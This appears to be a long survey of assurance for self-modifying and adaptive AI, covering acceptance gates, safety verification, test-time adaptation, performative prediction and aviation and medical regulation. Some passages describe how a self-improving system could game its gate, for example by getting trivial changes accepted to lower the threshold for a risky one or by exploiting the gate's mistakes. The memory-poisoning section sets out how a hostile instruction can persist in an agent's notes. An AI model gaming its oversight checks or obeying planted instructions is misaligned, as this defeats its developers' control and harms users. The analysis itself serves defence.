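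The budget rule sets α for each round. Let B be the budget that remains, ρ the fraction of it to spend in this round, and R the number of changes accepted so far. Apart from an upper limit on α, the rule is

α = ρ·B·(R + 1)

and the round uses up α/(R + 1) of the budget. With a budget of 0.10 over ten rounds and equal spending, every round uses up 0.01. In round one R is 0, so α is 0.01 and the change needs evidence of 100. If the gate accepts it, α rises to 0.02 in round two and the next change needs only 50. Without an acceptance, round two also needs 100.

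The threshold falls because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If an unacceptable change is accepted in round t, the final list has at least R + 1 entries, so the change adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share. This happens with probability at most α, so the round's expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is the amount deducted from the budget for that round. The expected contributions therefore add up to at most q.

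The same feature lets a system lower the threshold for a risky change by first getting a series of trivial, harmless changes accepted. The share of bad changes stays within the budget, but one of them may do serious harm.

TRUST also lets a language model adjust ρ. Before each test, the model reads the proposal and the history, and assigns more of the budget to changes it judges promising. Its mistakes can waste budget but cannot break the guarantee, because it decides before seeing the test's results.

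### What the experiments with TRUST found

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. The agents could edit their reasoning rules, memory, workflow and how they selected information, but not the underlying model. Each gate was run five times for each combination of benchmark and model, with 30 rounds per run. It tested each proposed change on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and another 300 tasks served only to measure the results.

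| Gate | Accepted changes that were inferior | Improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 |

"Inferior" here means any accepted change that brought no improvement, which is a stricter standard than the one in the guarantee. The other two gates were versions of Wu and colleagues' method. One accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all its runs, probably because there were so few tasks. Under one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, a change tested on 40 tasks would have to win by more than 32 points even in the first round.

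TRUST clearly accepted fewer harmful changes than the greedy gate, and its agents hardly ever lost the gains they had made, but its final score was only about one point higher. On average, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted in a run were inferior. PACE had an even lower percentage, though it also missed more good changes. TRUST's average seems to come from just two of its 30 runs, since the published averages and standard errors fit one run in which half of the accepted changes were inferior and another in which a third were. Five runs per setting are too few to measure such a rare event precisely.

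TRUST rejected about six in seven real improvements and still matched the greedy gate's gains, perhaps because Gao and colleagues gave the starting agents deliberate weaknesses so that there would be clear improvements to find. A few large repairs can account for most of the gain in such agents. An agent without these weaknesses would have to improve in small steps, which are much harder to confirm on 40 tasks.

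The experiments also used a budget of 0.30, rather than the 0.10 in the worked example. The guarantee therefore allowed up to 30% of accepted changes to be unacceptable, on average, though the actual results were much better. With a tolerance of 0.10, a change that lost nine points would still have counted as acceptable. Three such changes in a row would lose 27 points in total without a single violation. Wu and colleagues mention that this kind of gradual decline is called "bio-creep" in earlier research on updates to medical software.

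The guarantee holds only if the correction for reused tasks is large enough. Thirty rounds of 40 tasks would use each task in the pool six times on average. Gao and colleagues set β at 0.01, which assumes that reuse makes a change at the limit of the tolerance look no more than two points better than it is. They do not know how to find the right value from data. In one setting, 23% of accepted changes were inferior without the correction. None were inferior with a β of 0.03, but the larger correction also reduced the final gain.

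### A cap on what the system can become

A gate may also need to limit how flexible the system becomes. Polynomials of degree 9 can divide any ten points on a line into two classes in every possible way, so a perfect fit to ten points gives no information about an eleventh. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples a family of predictors can label in every possible way (10 for these polynomials).

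Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that may raise the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Each increase looks sensible, but if the degree can rise without limit, the agent can end up fitting any data at all. The standard guarantee in learning theory is that with enough examples, whatever their distribution, a learner will probably come close to the best predictor available to it. The paper proves that this guarantee holds only if there is a fixed upper limit on the VC dimension of the set of all predictors the agent could reach under its own rules.

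The limit has to apply to all reachable families taken together, because a system that can choose among a million families has a great deal of flexibility even if each family contains a single predictor and so has none on its own.

Their "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if the new family lies within a limit K fixed in advance and the error on separate validation data falls by at least 2·ε_V + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε_V allows for chance. With n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, ε_V is roughly proportional to

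√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 10, δ is 5% and n is 10,000, the error has to fall by about seven points plus τ. With 200 examples, the size of Gao and colleagues' pool, it would have to fall by about 51 points. This requirement lets the system reuse the same validation data any number of times, as long as nobody used those data to choose the limit or the thresholds. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable error is 10% and τ is one point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

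The proof assumes all examples come independently from one unchanging source. The guarantee it concerns covers every possible source, so a system that loses it may still learn from some of them. Large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still do well on new examples. A missing cap is therefore a reason to distrust a good validation score, but it doesn't prove that the system has got worse.

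Like Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues require that the system be unable to weaken its own gate. If the system is allowed to edit the gate, something else has to check those edits, and that check needs protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

### A change that defeats any automatic gate

An ideal gate would be sound, meaning it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning it never rejects an improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always reaches a decision can have both properties for all possible changes.

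Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and that the current program outputs 0. The proof constructs a new program that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on its own code, to find out whether the gate would accept it.
2. If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this program, it has accepted something no better than the current one, and if it rejects the program, it has missed an improvement. (A program can contain a copy of its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation.) Making the gate partly random does not help if its chance of error must stay below one third. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. This argument does not cover a gate that asks a person to decide.

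The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Because this test is sound, it must be incomplete. To show that a rewrite is better than a program that runs forever without an answer, the machine must prove that the old program will never output 1. No sound, fixed proof system can do this in every case, and Moser and colleagues show that such a test misses infinitely many improvements.

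The program in the proof is contrived, and the theorem does not predict how often real gates will fail. A system that can learn to predict its gate is more worrying, because it could then find changes that exploit the gate's mistakes without running the gate's code.

Bounded evaluation restores both properties in a limited sense. The gate gives every program at most T steps to answer, considers at most B proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run them all, pick an improvement whenever there is one, and never pick anything else. The troublesome program no longer defeats the gate, because it would have to run the gate within its own T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

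The gate is now sound and complete only for the score within the time limit, which may be a poor guide to the real score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs for a set of tasks, for example ten. The first program solves all ten, but none within the time limit. Each new version solves one more task in time and gets one more wrong. After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, as the gate correctly determined at each step, but the number of tasks the program eventually solves has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

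### Gates that test for safety

A gate protects safety only if its score measures safety. The coding agent that refused far fewer malicious requests when it used its notes had written those notes after solving ordinary software problems. A gate based on coding scores might well have accepted them on valid statistical evidence that the agent had improved at coding.

A developer can add a separate safety test and require every change to pass both it and the coding test. The chance of accepting a change that breaks the safety requirement is then no higher than the safety test's error rate, whatever the coding score. However, more good changes will be rejected, and the safety test needs a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, an agent has to handle 300 harmful requests without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that it fails on no more than 1% of requests like them.

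In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, Scrivens (2026) argues that tests of this kind cannot protect a system that keeps changing. The paper distinguishes a classifier, a gate that sorts changes into safe and unsafe by their features, from a verifier, which accepts only changes that it can prove safe. Let δ_n be the chance that an unsafe change passes in round n, and s_n the chance that a safe one does. Scrivens wants the sum of all the δ_n to be finite, so that risk does not accumulate without limit, and the sum of all the s_n to be infinite, so that the system never stops changing.

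For classifiers, Scrivens derives

s_n ≤ C·δ_n^b, with b below 1

where C and b depend on how much safe and unsafe changes resemble each other. If δ_n falls quickly enough, s_n has to fall as well, and its sum is finite. In one example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the δ_n add up to 1 over a million rounds. The s_n then add up to at most about 87. A verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would reach 500,000.

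The proposed verifier uses a safe region around the system's current parameters. Scrivens's example is a simulated robot that steers around three round obstacles, with a neural network of 240 parameters. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle, and let L be a limit on how far the path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. A change of length x shifts the path by at most L·x, so the robot stays clear of the obstacles whenever

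x < m / L

With m at 0.326 and L at 44.57, the safe region has a radius of 0.0073. The gate only has to measure the length of a change, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, while a full simulation takes 410 milliseconds. When the system reaches the edge of the region, a full check there can establish another region.

The geometry is sound if L is correct, but the contrast with classifiers is weaker than it looks. The limit on classifiers assumes that any set of changes with some chance of containing a safe one also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. Wherever the verifier works, its safe region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, so the assumption is false for a gate with access to all the parameters. A classifier could use the rule "accept if the change is shorter than 0.0073" and have the same perfect record. The theorem still applies to gates that receive only a summary in which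 safe and unsafe changes look alike. The verifier's real advantage is its proof about a particular region.

The experiments have a similar weakness. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), all 18 classifiers failed to meet the two conditions on the robot. They were tested on random changes with a typical length of about 0.155, of which about 19% were safe. The verifier was tested on changes with a typical length of about 0.005. It accepted all 500 without a mistake, but a gate that accepted everything would have done the same. The verifier would have rejected practically every change the classifiers were tested on, because those changes were about 21 times longer than the radius of its safe region.

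Scrivens's measure of usefulness also counts every safe change that passes, whether or not it improves anything. When Scrivens searched for improvements within one safe region, the robot's performance rose by about 3%. Larger gains required a chain of regions, each of which needed its own full check.

Finding the value of L is also difficult. For the robot, Scrivens estimated L, without proof, as 2.5 times the largest shift seen in about 300 trial changes. Proven limits exist for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but the safe radius for the largest of these is only 0.00003. Scrivens also relied on estimates for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The gate accepted 79% of 200 training steps and no check found a safety violation, though a stricter check with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed.

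Even a proven value of L holds only for the situations used to measure m. For the robot, these were 100 fixed pairs of starting points and destinations, so the certificate no longer applies if the robot's tasks change.

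## When one kind of threat produces the other

Scrivens's certificate showed that a defence against an internal threat can fail for an external reason, such as a change in the robot's tasks. Each threat can also cause the other directly, because new conditions can lead a system to rewrite itself and a system in service can change the conditions around it.

### Adapting to new conditions

When a car's vision network encounters thick fog that was missing from its training data, it can keep working badly or adjust itself. In test-time adaptation, a network changes some of its own parameters during use by learning from unlabelled inputs. This may reduce the external threat, but the developer has not tested the adjusted network.

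Without labels the network cannot measure its errors, so many methods train it to be more confident instead. For a yes-or-no output with probability q, they reduce the entropy

−q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q)

which falls from 0.67 at q = 0.6 to 0.33 at q = 0.9. This helps if the network already leans the right way. If it leans the wrong way, the same training hardens the mistake. Over a long period the errors can build up until the network gives only a few answers whatever it sees, which Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, call model collapse. Collapse even satisfies the training objective, since a network that gives one answer to everything with complete confidence has an entropy of zero.

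Resetting the network to its original parameters removes the errors, but also everything useful it has learned since. Lim and colleagues reset only when the network's answers become more concentrated than usual, and they start with the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin. But they note that a very large shift makes the network's own labels almost random, so their estimate of the danger is least reliable under such shifts, which are also the most dangerous.

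A different problem is that adapting to a mild shift can make an accurate model slightly worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tried three methods on an image classifier under 75 conditions (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths). The best method raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and from 27% to 67% on the hardest condition. Each method also made the classifier worse in six or seven conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus that the original had handled with at least 90% accuracy. The losses were small, about one point for a slight change in brightness. They found no collapse in a run of 256 batches, but that is short compared with the 1,000 steps that one standard method waits before each reset.

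Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, applied adaptation to six driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. They used recorded drives with added noise, fog, snow or glare. Their method repeats these steps as the images arrive:

1. It compares where the model had predicted the car would be by now with where the car actually is.
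2. It proposes a small change to the parameters that would reduce this error and make the model more confident about what it sees.
3. It trims the change so that no parameter moves far from a running average of its recent values.
4. It repeats the old prediction with the new parameters and keeps them only if the prediction improves. Otherwise it restores the previous ones.

The last step is a small acceptance gate. The results for one model, UniAD, under heavy noise show how much depends on it:

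| | Average error of the planned path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no adaptation | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
| Noisy images, no adaptation | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| Noisy images, full method | 1.25 m | 0.72% |
| Full method without the gate | 1.28 m | 0.96% |
| Full method, but training only on the position error | 1.29 m | 0.99% |

The full method recovered about a third of the loss caused by the noise. Without the gate, the planned paths were still better than with no adaptation, but collisions were slightly more frequent. The last row is more worrying because collisions rose even with the gate working. The gate checks the car's predicted position, and a path can be closer to the recorded one on average while passing too close to another car.

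Across all six models, adaptation on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the rise in collisions. The 36% is high largely because one model lost very little accuracy to the noise and regained nearly all of it. The other five averaged about 25%. In a more natural test, the team trained a model only in Boston and ran it on drives from three districts of Singapore, where its path error rose from 0.61 m to between 1.06 and 1.32 m. Adaptation reversed between 10% and 36% of that increase.

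These scenes were recordings, so the adapted plans never steered a car in them. The researchers also restored the original parameters at the start of each scene. Without these resets, the limit on each change would offer little protection over a long drive, because it is measured from a running average that also moves. With Fang and colleagues' settings, a parameter can differ from the average by at most 0.005, and each update moves the average a fifth of the way towards the new value. If every change reached the limit in the same direction, the average would move by 0.001 per update. After 1,000 updates, the parameter could be about 1.0 from its starting value, or 200 times the nominal limit.

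A fixed limit on how far the system can change from the tested version would suit an assurance case better, since a developer could in principle test that whole range in advance. Checking each new version separately is impractical because Weyns and colleagues require that people can audit the evidence behind a revised assurance argument, and these driving models adapt in about 20 milliseconds. But the system may need to change more than a fixed limit allows. Existing methods already fail under some shifts, such as the rocky terrain in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026).

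The same conflict between new and old abilities arises in language models when customers train them on their own data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the resulting loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting. The best remedy they tested was to replay earlier examples during the new training, which preserved safety without reducing performance on the customer's task. Replay requires suitable saved examples, which a model adapting by itself in the field may not have.

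### A system that changes its own surroundings

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's waiting cars added to the congestion that other Waymos then had to get through, so the fleet became part of its own environment. A prediction can also change what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and models them mathematically.

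In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use. A developer who notices that the data have changed will usually retrain, choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

But deploying the new model changes the data again. Retraining settles only if it reaches a stable point, a model that is already the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will do so if

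ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The loss function has minimum curvature γ, which is larger when the loss rises more steeply away from the best model, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ε·β/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if ε·β/γ is below 1.

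Their example is a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model gives the probability of heads as ½ + θ·x, while the true probability is ½ + μ·x + ε·θ·x, so a bolder forecast makes the forecast outcome more likely. Retraining on these data gives

θₜ₊₁ = μ + ε·θₜ

With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, θ starts at 0 and rises to 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, approaching μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.2667. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. At the stable point, the model forecasts a 76.7% chance of heads when x is +1, and heads come up exactly that often.

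A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one, though. The average squared error is 0.179 at the stable point but only 0.170 at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4. There the model forecasts a 90% chance of heads, and heads come up 80% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Training that aimed only for the lowest error could therefore favour models that push people towards predictable behaviour. A stable model is not necessarily safe, either. A bank's model can be stable because its high interest rates keep producing the defaults it predicts.

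When people react strongly to a model, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so with repeated retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A fleet of driverless cars could behave in a similar way. If its model predicts a road will be busy, the cars avoid it and the road is empty. After retraining on that data, the model predicts an empty road and the cars all take it.

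Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider the 2020 conditions plainly false in many real settings. For example, doctors often treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can change what happens to the patient. Farina and Perdomo's solution is to switch at random between several models. In the alternating example, suppose the developer uses forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50 equally often. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0. The average squared error is 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best single forecast on the same data, so retraining would gain almost nothing.

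They prove that such a mixture always exists, however people react, if the loss is convex in the parameters, but the loss of a large neural network is not convex. The number of models their method has to deploy also grows with the number of parameters, and they point out that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. For now this looks like a solution for small models.

Both papers also assume that the data depend only on the models in use, but people remember earlier models. Pedestrians who have learned that driverless cars always give way may keep stepping into the road after an update makes the cars less cautious. The difficulty starts even earlier for an assurance case, because traffic data from before the launch describe streets without the fleet.

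### Hostile content that stays in memory

An agent that reads web pages, e-mails or files takes in text that anybody may have written. If it keeps no memory, a hostile instruction in that text can affect only the current task. If the agent saves notes, the instruction can outlast its source:

1. The agent reads the hostile text during an ordinary task.
2. It saves a summary that preserves the instruction in some form.
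3. The task ends, and the original text may disappear.
4. During a later task, the agent retrieves the note as part of its own experience and acts on it.

Security researchers call this memory poisoning. It begins as an external threat and becomes an internal one, which defeats several defences. A filter on incoming text finds nothing when the harm occurs, because the text arrived weeks earlier. Comparing the model and program code with the tested versions also reveals no difference.

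A hostile page can do more damage when an agent has persistent memory. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads 50 pages a day, one page in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter stops 95% of those. A hostile page then gets through about once every 400 days. If the agent has no memory, the page affects one task. But if the agent saves a note from the page and retrieves it in a tenth of its 20 daily tasks, the page affects 60 tasks in the first month. If 1,000 such agents share one memory, two or three of these notes enter it every day, and each note can reach all the agents.

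The misleading memories in Shao and colleagues' study made most answers unsafe. This gives some idea of the effect a bad note can have once it is stored, but not of how often an outsider could plant one.

The more recent *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) studied language models that adjust their parameters, rather than notes in memory, to the task in front of them. Adjusting to the user's prompt alone, with no harmful training data, weakened the models' safety training and raised the average success rate of attacks from 4% to 17%, on a measure that allows ten attempts. Notes in memory work differently, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to them.

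In their 2017 position paper *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey argued that adaptive systems are more vulnerable to attack than fixed ones, especially if the attacker knows how they adapt. They offered no measurements, but gave the example of a system that opens a new communication channel as part of a legitimate adaptation and thereby gives attackers a new way in.

The most useful precaution is probably to record where each note came from. The agent can then treat notes that derive from outside text as information to check, and refuse to take instructions from them. If somebody discovers a hostile page, the developer can also delete every note that depends on it, including later notes based on earlier ones. Without such a record, the only safe repair is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, and possibly nobody knows when the attack happened.

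### Defences that go out of date

Run-time monitors guard mainly against external threats, but an update can disable them. If the developer retrains the network that a distance-based detector relies on, the network's features change, while the detector's stored averages and threshold are still based on the old features.

Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve, with the threshold set to let 95% of them pass. Unfamiliar images score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. An update then shifts all the scores by one standard deviation:

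| | False alarms | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 91% |
| After, if scores rise | 26% | 99% |
| After, if scores fall | 0.4% | 64% |

Somebody will notice the extra alarms if the scores rise. But if the scores fall, false alarms almost vanish and the monitor seems to have improved, even though it now misses over a third of the unfamiliar images instead of a tenth.

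Repairing the monitor after an ordinary update takes little work, because the developer needs only familiar images to set a new threshold. A system that modifies itself would have to reset the threshold after every change, using images that somebody has confirmed are familiar. If it uses whatever recent images it has, the monitor will gradually stop reporting the strange conditions it was supposed to detect.

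A change in the environment can likewise make a modification harmful after an acceptance gate has correctly approved it. Suppose a coding agent does 90% of its work in one programming language and 10% in another. A proposed modification raises its success rate by 3 points in the main language and lowers it by 10 in the other. The agent gains 1.7 points on average, so accepting the modification is correct. If the work later divides equally between the two languages, the same modification lowers the average success rate by 3.5 points, even though the agent has not changed since it was approved.

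Fang and colleagues observed a failure of this sort in their driving experiment when they blurred the images and gave the car false information about its position and heading. With typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees, adaptation still recovered 57.5% of the path accuracy UniAD had lost. With errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, it recovered none. Their gate compares predictions with the car's measured position, so positioning errors make that comparison unreliable. The collision rate still fell from 2.68% to 1.43%, for reasons that are less clear.

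Returning to the original version can also fail if conditions have changed. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises "blind anchoring", which means continuing to pull an adapting network back towards the original even when new conditions have made the original unreliable. In one hard test with gradually changing images, every method that used resets did worse than a method without them. The paper proposes weakening the pull when the original model seems unreliable, which requires a trustworthy way to judge its reliability.

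Each defence depends on conditions that the other threat can change, so some researchers link the two kinds of maintenance. The University of Tulsa's *Security Assurance for Adaptive System* describes two connected feedback loops, one that adapts the system and one that updates its security assurance case. An adaptation requires a new risk assessment, and a security fix may require further adaptation. This cycle could repeat several times before it settles, and the system needs a safe way to behave in the meantime.

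### Ariane 5 and the boundary of the system

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a good test of whether two threats this entangled are really distinct. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Its guidance units ran software carried over from Ariane 4, and one routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had always been small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number overflowed.

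The main unit and its backup ran the same software, and both shut down. The flight computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The official inquiry found that the routine did nothing useful after lift-off on Ariane 5, and that the project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

Whether this threat counts as external or internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It was external to the guidance unit, because the same software ran in a new environment. It was internal to the rocket, because the launcher had changed while the atmosphere and gravity had not. Similarly, an update to a driverless car's vision network is an internal change for the car but an external one for the planning software that receives the network's output.

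The ambiguity goes away once somebody fixes the boundary. Both engineers should still have concluded that Ariane 4's successful flights were little evidence of how the unit would perform at Ariane 5's speeds. The danger is that each team draws the boundary so that the change falls on the other side.

A deeper objection is that there is no true boundary between internal and external threats. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of intelligent agents, use the term embedded agency for the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts on. A person playing a video game is outside the game, but a robot's memory and processor are physical objects that heat, radiation or another program can alter. In Jackson's terms, the claim that the machine will keep satisfying S is an assumption about the world. On this view, an internal threat is an external threat to the part of the world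 that is the machine.

This seems correct as a description of the world, and it explains why memory poisoning is so hard to classify. But engineers use the distinction for a narrower purpose, which is to decide what to test again:

| What happened | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| A vision network adapted to fog | Accuracy tests of the old network, in any weather | Weather records and braking tests |
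| A fleet changed the traffic around it | Traffic data from before the launch, and test drives in that traffic | Bench measurements of the software's speed |
| A hostile page became a note in memory | Safety tests of the agent without the note | Tests of the language model by itself |
| An old guidance unit flew on a new rocket | The unit's flight record | Checks that the code matches its specification |

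The more often a system changes, the less work the distinction saves. For an agent that rewrites its memory after every task, tests of its overall behaviour are always slightly out of date, and the right-hand column contains only tests of its fixed parts.

### Can a system handle change that nobody anticipated?

Adaptation would be worth these complications if it let systems cope with conditions their designers had not thought of. Most researchers in Hezavehi and colleagues' survey thought it could, but 15 of the 51 disagreed.

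The 15 sceptics gave two main reasons. Nine wrote that a system cannot monitor a change that nobody anticipated, and six that it cannot respond to a change it was not built for. The majority's reasons varied in strength. Seven said that such systems *should* cope with the unanticipated, which is an ambition, and one of them added that the field had not yet achieved it. Six said that whether a system can cope depends on the size or frequency of the change. The largest group, 23, named ways a system might cope, such as machine learning, evolutionary search or help from a person.

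Part of the disagreement comes from the word "anticipate". A car can notice that it is slowing less than its brakes should make it slow, whether the cause is ice, spilled oil or something that doesn't exist yet. Its designers anticipated the symptom without anticipating the cause. The sceptics are therefore right that designers must anticipate something from the start, though it need not be the cause, as the optimists argue. The researchers disagreed about whether a system is aware of a change once it notices a symptom, or only once it identifies the cause.

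Noticing a symptom is enough to trigger a fallback, such as slowing down, but it helps much less with finding a new response, because the right one may depend on the cause. A system that learns a new response has also changed itself, so dealing with the external threat has created an internal one. Vassev and Hinchey point out that engineers cannot verify unforeseen behaviour by checking a formal model and can only simulate some of it. They would let a system adapt only within a set range that preserves properties such as safety, and require a person to approve any wider range.

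That rule seems sensible for cars and aircraft, though it gives up some of the flexibility the optimists hope for. They do not claim to have solved assurance. When Hezavehi and colleagues asked what makes uncertainty hard to handle in safety-critical adaptive systems, the most common answer, chosen by 44 of the 51 respondents, was the difficulty of providing assurances.

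## How regulators and standards treat each kind of threat

Several regulators now apply something like Vassev and Hinchey's rule that a person must approve any change outside a set range. The regulators' rules differ in detail, but most require a review before a developer's important changes to a system go into use. A change in the environment produces no new version to review, so the rules rely on somebody noticing it.

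### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats AI differently depending on whether it changes while in service.

*Learned AI* is trained before flight and then stays fixed. Its developer has to consider the range of conditions it will meet over its whole life, and the initial assurance is based on that range. The developer may use data recorded in flight to train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance. If conditions later depart from the expected range, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme handles the problem, as it does faults in ordinary equipment. This may be optimistic, because a network may keep giving confident answers when it meets unfamiliar scenery, which could make the problem harder to detect than a visible fault such as a cracked bracket.

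*Learning AI* keeps changing in service, so nobody can qualify each version. The FAA concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself, either as part of the learning process or by continuing during operation. It suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. The acceptance gates described earlier are one attempt to build assurance into the learning process.

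In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA thought regulators might agree within three to five years on methods for highly critical learned AI, which is fixed after training. It gave lower priority to learning AI, which keeps changing in use, and expected it to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. The FAA also listed run-time assurance as a research topic and asked why engineers would use a system only as a backup if it can guarantee safe performance. One reason may be that the backup can't do the whole job. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, can pull a jet up before it hits the ground but can't fly a mission.

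The roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for an industry standard on learned AI. Meanwhile, the FAA sets requirements project by project. It does not appear to have created a way to approve systems that learn in flight since the roadmap.

Its European counterpart, EASA, published a concept paper in March 2024 that covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. EASA also sets limits based on the equipment's safety level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will at first refuse level A or B components that learned from labelled examples. For components that learned from unlabelled data, it will initially accept only level D.

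The concept paper is more specific than the roadmap about environment assumptions. A developer has to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. The operational design domain then guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in service. The permitted range of one condition may depend on another, as with friction and detection distance in the braking example.

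EASA has since moved from guidance towards binding rules:

- On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on AI, according to EASA (2026), its paper for a conference of aviation authorities. They cover systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace, a drone news site, reports that reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow later.
- On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026), the announcement, lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions. With advanced automation, the human user may not be present at all.
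- By September 2026 the comment period on the proposed rules had closed and EASA's responses were pending, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

A regulator can accept reinforcement learning without accepting learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it and submit the frozen version for approval. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation. EASA and the FAA may well keep similar positions on this, since the FAA belonged to the group that helped draft EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

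### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application each time a manufacturer wants to significantly change an approved device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This suits a hip implant better than software that improves with every batch of data, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The agency first finalised its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A separate draft from August 2024 applied the same idea to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

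The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. For example, a plan might cover a hypothetical product that reads head scans and moves those with possible bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list.

1. *The planned modifications.* The manufacturer will retrain the network twice a year on new scans of adults, including scans from machines that were missing from the original data.
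2. *The protocol for making them.* It sets out how staff will collect and label scans, and how they will test and release each version. A new version must find at least 95% of the bleeds in 200 fresh scans that contain one, and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of normal scans.
3. *The impact assessment.* It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Retraining on new machines could make the network worse on old ones, for example, so the protocol also requires separate results for each type of machine.

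Suppose a retrained version finds 96% of the bleeds, raises false alarms on 8% of normal scans and does well on every type of machine. This change is within the plan, so the manufacturer can release it. Suppose the manufacturer then finds that the same network also detects skull fractures, and wants to sell it for that purpose. The manufacturer has to apply again, however accurate the network is, because the FDA has never reviewed the device for fractures and the plan doesn't cover this use. The guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios for such decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

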